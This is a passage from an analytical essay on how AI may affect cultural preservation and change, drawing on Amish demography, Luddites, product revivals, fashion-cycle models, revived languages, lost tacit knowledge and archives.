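Robin Hanson expects the insular religious groups mentioned earlier to outbreed everyone else as world population falls. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he argues that a group must be insular as well as have many children, because otherwise those children will adopt the small families of the surrounding culture. Even whole nations with their own languages and customs have not been separate enough to resist this.

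The forecast depends on growth continuing for a very long time. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* gives the Amish population as about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013. Those figures and newer ones from Elizabethtown College yield three different growth rates. The last column shows how long the Amish would take at each rate to reach 340 million, roughly the current US population.

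| Period | Time to double | Years until 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 2013 | 16 years | About 155 |
| 2017 to 2026 | 22 years | About 215 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 28 years | About 270 |

A single year's estimate is unreliable, but growth seems to have slowed. It would probably slow further, since 340 million people could not all live in small rural settlements. One of Hanson's readers points out that they would have to move to cities, where they would encounter mainstream culture and its smaller families. Commenters on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* add that a growing group may change from within, with liberal branches splitting off and becoming the majority.

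Hanson concedes in *The Insular Fertile Future* that many young people leave high-fertility subcultures, but this is a weaker objection to his argument for the Amish than for other groups. If Amish couples had five children and half of those children left, the community would still grow by a quarter each generation. Those who left would join the mainstream, though, so it would shrink more slowly than his argument implies.

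Large families may also depend on conditions that many members would change if they could. *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes the high Amish birth rate to keeping women at home with little education. If that is right, better schooling or new kinds of work could lower it within a generation.

Hanson makes an exception if people develop full artificial general intelligence or end aging before the decline. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that he doubts AI will be good and cheap enough within 50 to 100 years, and calls this view quite pessimistic. Recent progress in AI supports that criticism. The Amish would need at least 150 years to become a majority in the United States, and general AI or an end to aging could easily come long before then.

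His practical advice is interesting even if the forecast is wrong. He compares the Amish of the future, who would choose what to keep from mainstream culture, to the medieval monks who decided which Roman manuscripts were worth copying. He therefore advises people who want mainstream knowledge to survive to divide it into simple, separate parts that such groups could use without accepting the rest of the culture.

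### Communities sealed by AI

AI could also make an enclave so closed that its members never seriously consider leaving. Today, parents who want to shield their children from outside ideas have to check books, find teachers and live near like-minded families, and the children still meet outsiders when they grow up. An AI system could write thousands of absorbing novels that fit the family's faith, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.

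Parents would have good reason to fear the outside world if AI-made media became extremely addictive and every stranger online could have a machine-made plan for manipulating people. Suppose a pastor asks an AI how his congregation can keep its faith, and it recommends filters, lessons that prepare children for doubts, and constant monitoring. Some families follow the advice, and it works. If medicine also stopped aging, the same elders could stay in charge for centuries, and a group of Christian homeschoolers might still be teaching in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old.

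Many believers care more about the belief itself than about following evidence in general. If an AI told them that their faith was mistaken, they could switch to an AI that didn't. This counts against the optimistic view that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to be based on evidence.

The scenario assumes that AI remains under human control, that power stays widely spread, that everyone shares in the wealth and that governments neither forbid sealed communities nor require them to admit other views. It also assumes that these communities can keep outside influence out. A congregation that relied on a company's AI would depend on outsiders for its lessons, and an update could change what its children learned. The Amish, who are wary of any device that connects the home to the outside world, might see that danger sooner than most. The congregation could avoid the danger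 by running its own copy of a model. Its members could still quarrel, as the Amish do, and some would probably leave over it.

Small changes in the share of people who leave a community can have large effects over generations. Among the Amish, at most 15% of each generation leaves. At a 15% rate, a family line followed through one child per generation would have about a 20% chance of staying for ten generations. If AI cut the rate to 1%, the chance would be 90%. The community would keep its practices far more reliably, but its children would lose most of their chance to choose another life, and there would be fewer former members to teach those practices to outsiders.

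## Historical evidence: movements against mechanization, revivals and fashion cycles

The Amish keep old practices by living apart, but most people who dislike a change stay in the wider society and try to alter its course, as many critics of AI are doing now. Industrialization provoked a long series of movements that tried to do this. They hardly ever stopped a machine from spreading, but some of the laws and tastes they encouraged have lasted.

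### What opponents of industry changed

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops and smashed machines. They objected to how employers used machinery rather than to machinery itself. Nottinghamshire knitters, for example, had used knitting frames for generations, but they opposed employers who used them to make shoddy stockings with untrained labor. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers. The Yorkshire Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, and they lost completely. The county had about 100 machine-driven shears in 1806 and more than 1,400 in 1817, according to figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*.

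Farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in southern England in 1830 had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argue in *Captain Swing* that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. Many farmers had gained little from them, because threshing by hand gave laborers winter work and kept them off poor relief, which local taxes paid for. Machines later took over the work.

Competition makes mechanization hard to reverse. A mill owner who gave up powered shears would have lost business to one who kept them. A law can avoid this problem by binding every competitor at once. Acts of 1833 and 1847 limited working hours in British textile mills, first for children and then for women and teenagers, and limits on working hours are now normal in most of the world. Workers and reformers won these laws in campaigns after the Luddite movement, and the laws left the machines in use.

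Tastes can change without people giving up machines. In the 1720s Daniel Defoe called the hills of Westmorland, now part of England's Lake District, "barren and frightful." By the early nineteenth century, Romantic poets and painters had helped to make such places admired. William Wordsworth campaigned in 1844 against a railway to Windermere, in the Lake District, but it opened in 1847 and brought crowds who wanted to see the scenery he had praised. Britain made the area a national park in 1951, and the Romantic taste for wild landscape has now lasted two centuries.

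The Arts and Crafts movement of the late nineteenth century tried to bring back handwork. Its best-known figure, William Morris, learned plant dyeing from old books and working dyers. But handmade goods cost too much for ordinary households, and Morris complained of serving the luxury of the rich. The designer C. R. Ashbee's Guild of Handicraft lasted about twenty years before it failed, partly because the London shop Liberty sold similar-looking metalwork, made partly by machine, for less. The movement's most lasting success was in law and attitudes toward old buildings. In 1877 Morris helped found a society to protect them from destructive restoration, and English councils must still notify the society when someone applies to demolish a listed building.

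The lasting effect of the 1960s counterculture is harder to judge. Most of the communes that young Americans founded closed within a few years, and mass production continued. But living together before marriage, dressing informally and worrying about pollution all became ordinary. The contraceptive pill and rising incomes also encouraged some of these changes, so the counterculture was only partly responsible for them.

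If AI follows this pattern, people are unlikely to stop using it where it makes work cheaper. They are more likely to limit where employers, schools and publishers may use it, and to change what people admire.

### Old products that came back

Some products have nearly disappeared and then recovered. The figures for American beer and vinyl records come from industry counts, and those for Swiss watches come from Raffaelli (2013), *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*.

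| | Before the decline | Low point | After the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss share of the value of world watch exports | 55% (1970s) | About 30% (a decade later) | 55% (2008) |
| Breweries in the United States | 4,131 (1873) | Fewer than 100 (late 1970s) | More than 9,000 (2024) |
| Vinyl albums sold in the United States | 344 million (1977) | About 1 million (2006) | About 44 million (2024) |

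Battery-powered quartz watches, introduced in 1969, kept better time than mechanical ones and soon cost much less. By 1983 two-thirds of Swiss watchmaking jobs had disappeared. That year the historian David Landes wrote of the master craftsmen, "Their time has come and probably gone." Raffaelli traces how watchmakers then redefined the watch, from a precise instrument to a fashion accessory and finally a luxury good. *The Swiss Watch Industry*, an encyclopedia article, likewise attributes the rebirth of mechanical watches in the early 1990s more to marketing than to new technology.

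The Swiss watch industry recovered in the value of its sales but not in the number of watches. Its share of the watches produced worldwide fell from 45% to 10% during the crisis. If Swiss watches made up 10% of the number sold and 55% of the value, the average Swiss watch would cost eleven times as much as the average foreign one. Most people still tell the time with a quartz watch or a phone.

Beer and vinyl also returned as niches. Small independent brewers make about 13% of the beer sold in the United States, and streaming brings in most of the recording industry's revenue. The new breweries are unlike those of 1873, which mostly served one town. *Technology Reemergence* (2018), the published version of Raffaelli's study, treats the watch case as evidence that an old technology can grow again instead of being replaced by a new one. That is true, but the growth came in a different market.

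All three revivals began while some of the people or equipment survived. Swiss watchmakers trained before the crisis were still alive in the 1990s. American brewers could learn from Britain, Belgium and Germany, and a 1978 law let people practice brewing at home. The vinyl revival relied at first on decades-old presses, and record production is still fragile. In 2020 a fire destroyed one of the world's two factories making the lacquer discs used to cut most records.

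These are also cases that people remember because they succeeded. Nobody has widely revived the slide rule, although the instructions survive and collectors own thousands. A revival seems to need buyers who value the old way of making something for its own sake. Such buyers are easier to imagine for novels and songs than for invoices. If human writing survived the way Swiss watchmaking has, a small trade could keep the skill alive, but most people would rarely read what it produced.

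### Why fashions turn

Tastes also change without a movement or a marketing campaign. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) shows that fashions rise and fall if people copy each other's preferences as well as the traits. For example, people who like a new kind of hat but don't have one are especially likely to copy someone wearing it, and people who wear one without liking it are especially likely to give it up when they meet someone who neither owns nor likes one.

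The table applies the rule to an imaginary town of 100 people. It shows how many pairs of people could help the hat spread or disappear by meeting, assuming both kinds of meeting are equally influential.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Like the hat but have none | 60 | 5 |
| Have it and like it | 4 | 10 |
| Have it but don't care for it | 1 | 50 |
| Neither have it nor like it | 35 | 35 |
| Pairs that favor the hat | 60 × 5 = 300 | 5 × 60 = 300 |
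| Pairs that count against it | 1 × 35 = 35 | 50 × 35 = 1,750 |

Owners stop liking the hat because enthusiasts copy other people's attitudes more than indifferent people do. An enthusiast pays attention to anyone in a hat and may pick up that person's indifference. Someone who doesn't care about hats pays less attention to people wearing them, and so is less likely to pick up their enthusiasm. Even a trait that starts out common, perhaps through heavy promotion, soon disappears in the model unless enough people like it.

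A larger version of the model, with many traits, also matches a pattern in real data on American first names and 154 dog breeds, where those that become popular quickly tend to lose popularity quickly. *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (Berger and Le Mens, 2009) found the same for first names in France and the United States over more than a century. Expectant parents were more reluctant to choose names that had recently risen sharply, because they saw fads as bad.

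Acerbi and colleagues do not assume that anyone avoids what is common, but other researchers have found that people do. *Who Drives Divergence?*, which describes seven studies, found that people drop tastes when outsiders adopt them. *The Hunt Opinion Model* (Apriasz, Krueger and colleagues, 2016) produces recurring cycles from "followers," who imitate everybody, and "snobs," who imitate each other and do the opposite of the followers. Boredom alone may be enough to keep fashions changing. In *Modeling fashion as an emergent collective behavior of bored individuals*, 200 simulated people who tire of familiar colors keep producing new color trends, with long calm periods and short bursts of change.

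British parents seem to behave similarly. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice* suggests that they pick a rare name because it is rare, until growing use makes it less appealing. Rebekah became more popular after Rebecca had become common, and some spellings, such as Abbygael, appeared in only one year of a two-decade dataset.

Some things stay popular long after they become common. Acerbi and colleagues give the examples of the names Mary and John, and the standard tie knot, which has been popular since the early twentieth century. Their model can account for such classics, unlike a model in which high-status people abandon whatever others copy. This is partly because, when a trait is common, at least one person who has it is likely to be admired for something else. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* warns that researchers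 who study only practices that look like fads will overestimate the importance of changes in popularity.

Names, colors and skirt lengths cycle easily because one choice works about as well as another, each person can switch with little effort, and old options remain freely available. The name Emma was among the three most popular for American girls in 1880, had fallen out of the top 400 by the mid-1970s and was first in 2008. Traits are much less likely to cycle if they save labor, depend on a skill that takes years to learn, or have to match what everyone else does. Countries do not change their alphabets or give up the clean water that prevents cholera just for novelty.

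Some traits of AI-influenced culture are more subject to fashion than others. The glossy look of AI pictures could become embarrassing within a few years, as some words that chatbots use often already have. Using AI to write meeting minutes is less likely to go out of fashion, because people do it to save time. A fashion cycle could therefore remove the recognizable signs of AI without reducing people's dependence on it.

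### How strong resistance to AI is now

The latest Deezer figures, from Wendel, are easier to interpret next to those from a year before, from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*:

| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated tracks delivered each day | Over 50,000 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Share of all tracks delivered | 34% | Over 50% on peak days |
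| Share of streams | About 0.5% | 1 to 3% |

AI music's share of streams on Deezer at least doubled in under a year, but much of that may be fraud, in which bots play tracks to collect royalties. Deezer estimated that up to 70% of AI streams were fraudulent at the first date and up to 85% at the second. At those upper limits, real listening went from 0.15% of all streams to between 0.15% and 0.45%, so it might not have grown at all. Deezer keeps AI music out of its recommendations, so the low figure doesn't show that listeners reject it. In a blind test for the company's 2025 survey, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from a human one.

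People's stated opinions of AI are much more negative than their use of it would suggest. Wendel reports that in the 2026 Deezer-Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 49% used AI at least weekly, up 13 points in a year, but only 17% said they trusted it. The share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%, compared with 61% of Brazilians. *AI Is Not Cool. That Matters More Than Silicon Valley Thinks* (Santamaria, 2026) describes this combination of rising use and negative opinion as adoption without affection, and links it to the appeal of vinyl, film photography and craft among people too young to be nostalgic for them.

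American concern about AI goes well beyond music. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Opposition that crosses party lines has a better chance of producing laws. But the question was about speed, and people can want slower development without wanting to give up chatbots.

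#### Labels for human work

Some writers and musicians are trying to create the kind of market that saved the mechanical watch. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark (*Human Authored Certification*) means a person wrote a book's text. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that almost 3,000 Canadian writers can now use a similar label, which permits AI for research and outlining. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and wrote a disclosure rule into a model contract. Hecker's *El sello de calidad que crece ante el avance de la IA* (2026) finds that such certificates are also multiplying in film, music and advertising.

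Buyers can open the back of a watch to see whether it is mechanical, but they cannot check a novel in the same way. One of the first questions about the Canadian label was how anyone would verify that authors used it honestly, according to a newsletter by one of the label's organizers (*What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026). Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) argues that such labels in music will remain marketing promises until the industry adopts a neutral standard.

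Sales figures can mislead as well. In Hypebot's *Is AI Slop Giving Artists and Creators a New Life?* (2026), an employee of the freelance marketplace Fiverr reports a 466% rise in demand on the site for people to write melodies and lyrics over existing beats. Fiverr profits from such work, and a large percentage increase can still mean few jobs. The same article reports a 641% rise in searches for freelancers who can "humanize" AI content. Many of those customers presumably want to hide their use of AI rather than resist it.

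#### School bans

The two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the district's enrollment, according to Klein (2026) in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had blocked it the next month, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

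The return of the bans is evidence that institutions can reverse a policy twice within four years, but it is weaker evidence that children will grow up without AI. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, notes that New York still allows controlled trials in high schools, that the Los Angeles rule mainly covers district-owned devices, and that neither policy covers students' own devices at home. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, adds that a district may be unable to switch generative AI off completely.

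#### Whether the backlash is fading

Coffin (2026), in *Anti-AI's Cultural Moment Is Over*, expects people to keep complaining about AI but thinks its critics are losing their moral authority. He describes users of a television fan group attacking someone over a joke image that turned out not to be AI-made. He also says strangers harassed his brother, a musician, over false claims that his songs were AI-generated, until his brother released the separate recorded tracks and studio footage. Coffin argues that such cruelty repels people with no strong view of AI.

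The surveys give his prediction limited support. The share of streaming users who want to filter out AI music fell from 45% to 41% in a year, and AI use is growing quickly. But the share of respondents who fear that AI will reduce creativity in music rose slightly, to 67%, and American attitudes hardened. People seem to be getting used to AI faster than they are coming to like it. Victorians complained about factories while buying factory goods, which suggests that this could continue for a long time.

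### How dissenting scenes could be lost

Many changes in taste have started in small scenes whose members disliked what most people enjoyed. A scene needs people who make work, places to meet, ways to circulate the work, and time before the mainstream takes notice. Hip-hop grew out of parties in the Bronx from 1973, and its first big commercial hit, "Rapper's Delight," came out in 1979. In those six years, DJs and rappers developed their techniques mainly for each other.

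AI could shorten that period drastically, because a model can imitate a new sound or drawing style within days once it has examples. Suppose a scene takes a year to develop a style and drops it once outsiders have copied it. If copying takes six years, the scene always has a style of its own, but if copying takes two weeks, it has one for only about two weeks a year. Ashbee's guild faced a slower version of this problem with Liberty's cheaper metalwork.

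Imitation can even discredit a trait for the people who had it first. Horwath notes that many writers loved the em dash before chatbots overused it, and it is now a mark of "AI slop." False accusations like the one against Coffin's brother add to the harm, because a musician who prefers not to appear on camera may have to prove that a person made the songs.

China's micro-dramas, very short serials watched on phones, show what can happen to channels and makers. AI made about 275,000 of the 367,000 released in the first half of 2026, or 75%, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Phoenix Finance (2026). When a plot succeeds, near-identical versions appear at once across the industry. One screenwriter's output doubled to more than ten scripts a month after her studio required staff to use AI from March, but she lost her enthusiasm and left the business. An illustrator searching for photographs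 of jellyfish got pages of AI images first. The report also describes viewers turning to visibly handmade work. However, it rests on a handful of interviews, and micro-dramas were already formulaic before AI.

The opposing argument is that new scenes often depend on cheap tools. Roland, a Japanese instrument maker, stopped producing its TB-303 bass synthesizer in the mid-1980s after poor sales. Young musicians in Chicago bought secondhand ones, used the controls in ways the designers had not intended and created acid house. Today a singer with no budget can use AI to make a video or translate lyrics for listeners abroad. Coffin argues that AI is making it harder for corporations to control how people make and distribute culture. A scene of thirty people might now produce a film that once needed a studio.

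Cheap tools make it easier to produce work, but they don't guarantee an audience, because everyone else has the same tools and more works compete for attention. They also do little to provide places to meet. A scene has to hold together long enough to act as a committed minority if it is to change the wider culture, and its members may have less reason to seek one another out when each gets entertainment made for their own taste.

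Scenes can respond by caring more about what is hard to copy, such as live performance, personal friendships and knowing who played with whom. AI can imitate a band's recordings in an afternoon, but it can't reproduce the experience of having been at the early concerts. Some Berlin nightclubs already put stickers over visitors' phone cameras, which stops anyone from posting the music and clothes online the same night. The stickers also make the scene harder to find for teenagers in other towns who might have joined it.

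## Evidence from archives: what can be restored from records

The revivals of Swiss watchmaking and American brewing began while people who knew the old work were still alive. Once such people have died, anyone who wants to revive a practice has to work from records, which preserve some parts of it much better than others. A cookbook gives ingredients and quantities, but a cook who reads "knead until the dough feels right" must already know how it should feel. Writers also leave out what every reader of their time knew, which is often what a reader needs centuries later.

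### Three revived languages

Languages make a good test of what records can do, because people have tried to revive them from very different amounts of evidence.

Hebrew had the most continuing use to build on. It stopped being an everyday spoken language about 1,800 years ago, but Jews went on praying, studying and writing in it, and Jews from different countries sometimes used it to talk to each other. By the nineteenth century it had newspapers and novels. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, raised his son to speak only Hebrew, and teachers then spread it through schools. By the end of the First World War, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine reported it as their main language.

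The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had to revive their language from documents, because its last fluent speakers died in the nineteenth century. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag woman, began the project in 1993 and later studied linguistics at MIT to pursue it. The documents were unusually good. The missionary John Eliot printed a complete Bible in the language in 1663, and Wampanoag people left deeds, wills and letters. Linguists can use the Bible as a very long bilingual text by comparing each verse with the English. Related living languages helped with pronunciation and missing words.

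People in Tasmania once spoke perhaps a dozen languages. The last native speaker of any of them, Fanny Cochrane Smith, died in 1905. When two linguists interviewed her granddaughters in 1972, the women could supply five words, one sentence and a short song. The linguists found almost nothing on grammar and no continuous texts in the written records, and they gave up on reconstructing a language. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre later combined words from several of the old languages into a new one, palawa kani.

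| | What survived | Speakers | How the revived language differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Daily worship, study and writing | About 9 million | Merged sounds, a changed verb system, many new words and European turns of phrase |
| Wampanoag | A Bible and Native people's own documents | A few child native speakers, about 15 proficient adults and 500 learners (2014) | Partly reconstructed pronunciation, new words for modern life |
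| palawa kani | Word lists and a few recordings | Probably hundreds of learners | A composite that no earlier Tasmanian spoke |

Even Hebrew changed enough that the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers the modern language a hybrid with Yiddish and other languages, and prefers to call it "Israeli." Most linguists still call it Hebrew, and Israelis can read much of the Bible without a translation. Palawa kani has far less continuity with the past, but it gives Aboriginal Tasmanians a language of their own, which they wanted for speeches, songs and place names.

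The surviving evidence limits how closely a revived language can match the old one, but it explains much less about how many people speak it. Immigrants to Palestine arrived with dozens of languages and needed a common one, so Hebrew was useful as well as meaningful, and it later had state support. Every Wampanoag learner already speaks English, so they don't need Wampanoag as a common language.

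### What written instructions leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the ability to design nuclear weapons could be lost even though governments keep many documents about them. They drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections. Designers have to judge, for example, how far to trust a computer model of an explosion when a new design differs from anything tested before, and they learn such judgment over years of working with experienced colleagues. If design stopped and no new generation learned this judgment, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later program would partly have to reinvent them.

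Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb, but the Soviets still took about four years after the war to test one. This fits the argument, but Soviet scientists also spent much of that time obtaining uranium and making plutonium. A future program would also have advantages, including better computers and the knowledge that a bomb is possible.

Physics Today quotes the two sociologists' definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." If an expert has never written something down but could explain it, an archivist can interview or film her before she retires. If she can't put it into words, somebody has to train with her.

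The US government ran into this kind of loss with Fogbank, a secret material it needed to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities. In 2000 the agency considered an easier substitute but decided against it, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was a year late. The problems cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready.

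Los Alamos National Laboratory later traced the trouble with Fogbank to an impurity in one of the raw materials. The original process had depended on this impurity, which the modern process removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not realized that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it or told an apprentice about it. Their method worked only because their supplies happened to contain it.

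Fogbank is better evidence that recovering a lost skill is costly than that a skill can be lost permanently. GAO blames much of the delay on poor management, noting that the new plant opened a year late and the warheads were late by almost exactly as long. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that production only needed proper emphasis. NukeWatch favors disarmament and objected when officials used the loss to argue for new warheads, so it had a motive to play the problem down, but the outcome supports its argument. The agency had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, as a post by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. It also had a pilot plant, a large budget and a customer, the Navy, that strongly preferred the original material, and few lost crafts have any of these.

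### Who looks after records and skills

UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage, the main international agreement on the subject, addresses tacit knowledge by asking states to support the people who teach crafts, rituals, music, oral traditions and similar practices, as well as to document the practices themselves. More than 180 states have joined. Japan had already been doing this for half a century. It pays masters of traditional arts, popularly known as Living National Treasures, two million yen a year to keep working and train successors. A UNESCO listing brings much less than that, and many listed practices, such as baking baguettes, are in no danger.

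National libraries preserve published work, and in many countries the law requires publishers to give them a copy of everything they issue. Since 2013, British libraries have also been allowed to copy the country's websites without asking each owner, but readers must usually visit a library to see the copies. The largest web collection belongs to the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit. It has saved more than a trillion pages since 1996, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. Dated copies like these also give researchers the human baseline they need to measure AI's influence.

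Long-term vaults are meant to preserve records even if libraries are lost. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on reels of film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic island group. The reels come with a guide for future readers on how to decode them. A vault like this is slow to update and awkward to consult, so it is better suited to holding a last backup than a copy in regular use.

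### How records disappear

A 2024 Pew Research Center study found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later, as were about a quarter of all the pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023. The Internet Archive says its Wayback Machine, which lets people view old pages, holds roughly 15% of the missing pages. So of every 100 pages from that decade, about 25 have vanished from the live web, and about 4 of those can still be read in the Wayback Machine. Many of the other 21 were probably shop listings and similar pages, but nobody can check.

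Cyberattacks have mostly cut off access to collections without destroying them. An attack on the British Library in October 2023 disabled its online catalog for more than two months. A year later, attackers took the Internet Archive offline for days and stole data on 31 million user accounts. Both institutions kept their holdings, but a smaller archive without good backups might lose its collection.

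A newer threat comes from news publishers, who are restricting archives' access to their sites because they fear that AI companies will copy the archived articles. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted 241 news sites in January that asked the Archive to keep away at least one of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages). In May they counted 382, of which 342 were local, though some of the increase may be because they had added sites and crawlers to their search. No publisher has confirmed to them that an AI company took its articles this way. The New York Times also blocks the crawlers technically. It told the same reporters that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access" to its content (quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*).

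Publishers have a real interest to protect, but blocking archives could leave permanent gaps in the record. Newspapers edit and delete stories after publication, and archived pages are often the only reliable record of the first version, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Publishers can also lose track of their own work. The Wayback Machine's director recalls a senior researcher at the Times thanking him for material the paper could no longer find in its own archives. One compromise would be to let archives copy articles now but open them to the public only years later. National libraries already accept a similar restriction by confining web copies to their reading rooms.

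### What AI can read

AI is also making old records much easier to use. In autumn 2026 Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Working from a single blurry reproduction in a 1969 army journal, the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which are usually jobs for different specialists (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026). Church had to learn "very little" about codes or the period (The Straits Times, *'Mixed feelings'*, 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

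The same article describes work on archives too large or too fragile for people to read. Researchers in Italy announced in June that they had virtually unrolled a complete scroll from Herculaneum, carbonized by Vesuvius in 79 AD, and found a treatise on ethics. A project in Paris is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Another project is reading 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records from Notre-Dame Cathedral, a task that would take several decades by hand.

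The Notre-Dame system gets 88% to 94% of characters right. If errors fell at random, it would read a six-letter name perfectly 46% to 69% of the time. At the lower rate, a search for someone the notaries mentioned five times would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mention, but a search for someone they mentioned once would fail more often than not. Searches that allow for misspellings would do better, but historians who rely on them will still find prominent people more easily than obscure ones.

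AI can help with endangered languages if enough text survives. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. In 2023 researchers tested whether language models could learn it from one grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. By early 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Researchers later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences and hardly any from the grammatical explanations. That is encouraging for Wampanoag, which has a Bible translation, but much less so for palawa kani, which has no continuous texts.

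### When AI fills the gaps

A model that completes a damaged record may produce something plausible but wrong, though with ciphers it is often possible to tell. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. As the mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s, English is so predictable that each extra letter of text rules out roughly eight in nine of the keys that still gave a readable message. After about 28 letters, usually only the right key is left. More elaborate ciphers need more text, but two dozen lines like those in the Napoleonic letter should normally be enough to expose a wrong solution.

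Short texts are riskier. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that an Anthropic model had solved a two-line, 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but a reader promptly replied with a link to a purported refutation.

If a model invented verb endings while reconstructing one of the old Tasmanian languages, no one could check them against documents or speakers. Errors can also spread in languages that still have speakers. Greenlandic has more than 50,000, but non-speakers wrote most of the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, often with machine translation. In 2025, Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close it. Models trained on such pages can repeat their mistakes.

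Careful design can reduce the risk that invented material is mistaken for the original. Teams reading the Herculaneum scrolls have used models that process patches too small to contain a whole letter, so the models can detect ink but cannot fill in letters from learned shapes. Language projects could label every word as recorded, inferred from a related language or newly coined. Learners could still use the invented words, and later generations could replace them if they found better evidence.

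### Why a record may go unused

Eliot's Bible was in libraries for more than a century after the last fluent speakers of Wampanoag died, but nobody set out to speak the language again until 1993. Ireland had far more resources for reviving its language, including native speakers, a large literature and, since 1922, its own government, which made Irish a school subject. In the 2022 census, almost 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside education.

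An archive can help people revive a practice after everyone who knew it has died, but only if someone wants to revive it. Suppose that in each generation there is a 10% chance that some group will want to revive a certain craft, and that good records are enough for them to succeed. Over ten generations, an archive that never fails gives a 65% chance of a revival. A 5% risk of destruction in each generation reduces that to 52%, so better protection is worth having. But if AI-made substitutes cut the chance of interest to 1% per generation, even an archive that never fails gives only about a 10% chance.

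Records can sometimes create interest, as when Renaissance scholars read ancient manuscripts and began to imitate them. AI could make this more common by letting anyone read a scroll or a notary's shorthand. It could also take away one reason people had for learning to read such records. One code-breaker told fellow code-breaker Tomokiyo, "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo said he had mixed feelings about seeing such difficult problems solved so easily.

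## The record of past predictions that new media would ruin culture

People have predicted that new media would damage culture since at least the fourth century BC. Most of the media they feared are now ordinary, but this does not show that the predictions were wrong or that worries about AI are unfounded. People whose values have changed tend to approve of the change, so a loss may have happened even if hardly anyone regrets it. Assessing each prediction fairly therefore means comparing what the writer said would happen with what was later measured, to determine whether the loss occurred fully, partly or not at all.

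### Writing and memory

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that writing will weaken memory, because people will rely on marks outside themselves instead of exercising it, and that they will seem wise without understanding much. Socrates adds that a text, unlike a teacher, can't answer questions.

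Nobody tested the memories of Greeks before and after writing spread, so the best evidence comes from places where literacy arrived late. In the 1930s the American scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded Yugoslav singers, many of them illiterate, who composed epics of thousands of lines as they performed. Lord concluded that singers lost this ability once they came to think of a song as a fixed text. Thamus was right about this kind of skill, which few people miss, but writing did not destroy memory in general. Many Muslims still learn the whole Quran by heart.

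### Sousa and the amateur musician

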